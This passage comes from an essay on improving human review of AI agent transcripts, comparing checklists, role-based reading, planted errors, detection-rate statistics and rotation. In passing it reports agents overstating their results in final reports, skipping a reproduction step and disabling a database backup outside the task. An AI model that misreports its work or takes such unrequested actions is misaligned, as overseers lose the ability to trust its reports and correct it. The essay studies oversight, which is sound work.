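The quick answers let all four deviations through, while honest answers to the questions on the right would expose them. But whoever writes a checklist has to foresee each kind of deviation, and a writer who knows the same routine as the reviewers will tend to foresee the same ones they do. Reviewers may also consider the review done once they complete the list, much as some programmers stopped checking an agent's code once the required checks had passed.

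Rewording the items is only a suggestion, and it would make reviews slower. A reviewer might spend several minutes finding the line that answers one question, and a team under pressure will be tempted to go back to ticking boxes.

Open questions may avoid some of these problems. The Journal of Accountancy mentions research in which auditors who answered open-ended questions and listed fraud risks themselves outperformed those who relied on a ready-made checklist. For transcripts, a team could ask reviewers to list three ways the specific fix under review could look finished and still be wrong.

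### Assigned viewpoints

In the 1990s, Basili and other software researchers developed perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer reads a document from the point of view of someone who will have to use it. For example, a reviewer acting as a tester drafts tests from the document, while one acting as a designer sketches a design. The reviewers have to produce something from the text, so they can't just agree with it. Experiments comparing checklists with methods that give reviewers a scenario to follow have had conflicting results.

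Three roles could cover the billing run. A tester would want to see the program fail before the fix and pass afterwards, so they would look for the missing reproduction and open the test output. An engineer responsible for the database would look for commands that affect it and find the disabled backup. Someone who answers customers' complaints might ask whether refunds had the same fault, which would lead them back to the search at step 2.

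Each role also gives the reader a narrow goal, and radiologists who were looking for lung nodules often missed a large breast mass. The method therefore needs several readers whose roles have them look for different things. Audit research is somewhat encouraging, since seniors and managers who reviewed the same papers separately found largely different errors. But three readers per transcript would be expensive, and one person who takes the roles in turn may carry a false belief from one to the next. If that person decides as the tester that the agent reproduced the fault, they won't reconsider the question in the other roles.

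Auditors can also take the viewpoint of someone who might be cheating. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification*, Simon prompted some auditors to link warning signs to what a company's managers wanted to achieve, such as an unbroken run of rising profits. These auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks without listing more risks overall, so the prompt seems to have improved their accuracy. Auditors who identified more relevant risks then chose more procedures that targeted the fraud.

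Simon also had some auditors write down their expectations of the company's results before seeing them, but this didn't increase the benefit. That is a small reason to doubt that it would help to have reviewers list what a proper fix requires before they read an agent's report.

The equivalent question for a transcript is which shortcuts would let an agent report success without doing the work. This question helps reviewers find false claims and substitutions, because most of the false claims that agents admitted to in real sessions overstated what they had achieved. It would help less with finding the disabled backup, because disabling the backup doesn't make the fix look any better.

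### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Airport security software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. This is called threat image projection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors in agents' output in the same way, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Neither source reports a trial with people who review agents.

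One reason to plant errors is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. To estimate the possible benefit, take the earlier example of a reviewer who has a d′ of 2 and tries to make as few errors as possible when 1% of real transcripts are faulty. If planted errors bring the apparent rate up to 10%, the best criterion becomes less strict:

| Apparent share of faulty transcripts | Faults caught per 1,000 real transcripts | False alarms per 1,000 real transcripts |
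|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 of 10 | Fewer than 1 |
| 10% | About 5 of 10 | About 18 |

The reviewer's d′ is still 2. The team just gets four more catches in exchange for about 17 more false alarms.

Short bursts of practice might achieve the same thing with less effort. A reviewer could begin the day with ten transcripts, half of them faulty, and learn after each one whether the verdict was right. In search experiments, bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms, as we would expect from a change in criterion. The practice would probably need to be regular, because the programmers who fixed more silent defects right after a visible failure seemed to lose that gain after one success.

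Planted errors could also weaken the script itself, which a change in criterion wouldn't do. A reviewer who regularly finds that an agent skipped the reproduction step has less reason to assume that the next agent completed it. The planted errors would have to be omissions, though, and airport screening provides no evidence about those because a bag has no expected steps to leave out.

### What a detection rate measures

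Planted errors also give a team something it otherwise lacks, which is a count of misses. Suppose the team plants 40 deviations over a month and its reviewers catch 26, a detection rate of 65%. With so few cases, chance could have moved the figure a long way. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* cases:

(*p* + *k*²/2*n* ± *k* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *k*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *k*²/*n*)

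Here *k* is 1.96, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 40, the formula becomes (0.698 ± 0.155) ÷ 1.096, or roughly 50% to 78%. If the reviewers catch 31 of 40 the following month, the rise from 65% to 78% could easily be luck. The team would need about 350 planted deviations to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, so a handful of misses is too few to judge an individual reviewer.

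More data wouldn't fix the other problem, which is that the rate applies only to the kinds of deviation the team planted. Suppose the 40 were 28 additions, of which reviewers caught 23, and 12 omissions, of which they caught 3. The detection rates are then 82% for additions and 25% for omissions. If three quarters of the real deviations are omissions, the reviewers are catching about 39% of them:

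0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.39

A team can make this correction only if it knows the real mix of deviations, but it mostly learns about the ones that somebody noticed. The calculation also omits any kind of deviation that nobody thought to plant.

The mix of planted errors is likely to lean towards additions because they are the easiest to plant. Someone can insert a command and its result into a transcript in a minute. To plant a substitution, they have to change a file name and everything that depends on it, such as the number of tests. A convincing omission takes the most care because they have to delete the step and every later mention of it. For a contradiction, they only have to change a sentence in the final report, but it has to conflict with something far enough back in the transcript. If the edits leave traces, such as a gap in the time stamps, reviewers may learn to spot those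 traces instead of the deviations.

False alarms are harder to count. A reviewer who objects to an unaltered transcript may be mistaken or may have found a real fault, and someone has to look closely to find out which.

### Rotation, friction and practice

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. Their remedies are proposals in a position paper, drawn from research on automation, and include:

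- **Breaks and shifts**, so that nobody reviews for too long or carries a long task alone.
- **Rotation** between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it.
- **Regular practice** at the underlying work without AI.
- **Separate roles**, so that the reviewer isn't someone who benefits from approving the work.
- **Friction**, meaning deliberate interruptions such as having to record a view before seeing the agent's.

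They point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on reviewers noticing that their own judgment has slipped. This is an advantage because people's confidence has tracked their accuracy poorly in reviews.

Friction is the only item on this list that researchers have tried in a setting close to agent review, and the results were mixed. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) also recommend deliberate friction, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents. They stress that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it, and that companies must give reviewers the time and authority to act on what they find.

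The audit studies provide indirect evidence about the other proposals. Junior auditors caught more mechanical errors after doing basic audit tasks themselves, which supports regular practice, and reviewers seem more alert to contrary evidence than preparers, which supports separate roles. But expertise in one industry carried over poorly to another, so rotation could leave reviewers without knowledge they need. A reviewer who has just moved from a shopping site to the billing program may not know that refunds use the same date comparison. Rotating people between reviewing and programming within one project would avoid this.

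Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of fatigue, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to game the measure. For example, a reviewer could increase the recorded review time by leaving a transcript open without reading it.

### Which measures suit which deviations

The table shows what each measure would probably do for the four kinds of deviation. These are predictions, since nobody has compared the measures on agent transcripts.

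| Measure | Omission | Substitution | Addition | Distant contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to look for changes outside the task | Little help | Little help | Should help most | Little help |
| Checklist | Helps if it names the step and requires evidence | Helps if it requires the exact file or command | Helps only if it covers unplanned changes | Helps if it says what to compare |
| Assigned viewpoints | Helps if a role needs the missing step | Helps if a role uses the result | Helps if a role covers the affected system | Helps if a role follows the fault beyond the first file |
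| Planted errors with feedback | May weaken the assumption that the step happened | May teach reviewers to read file names | Should help, mainly with familiar kinds | May encourage looking back |
| Breaks and rotation | Little help if a script is the cause | May reduce careless misses | May reduce careless misses | May help, since comparing takes effort |

The evidence for prompts applies best to transcript review, because Braz and colleagues tested programmers on realistic code. But their reviewers looked for faults in 160 lines of finished code, while a transcript may have hundreds of steps. Security is also a familiar subject, and a prompt to "look for changes outside the task" may be too vague to work as well as a security prompt.

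The fraud experiments are less similar to transcript review. Auditors read about a company and gave an overall rating, so the results show how a checklist affects suspicion but not which missing or misplaced steps it helps people find. Airport screening is even less similar. It shows that an organization can plant errors in everyday work, but screeners look at a picture for a few seconds, while transcript reviewers have to follow and remember a sequence.
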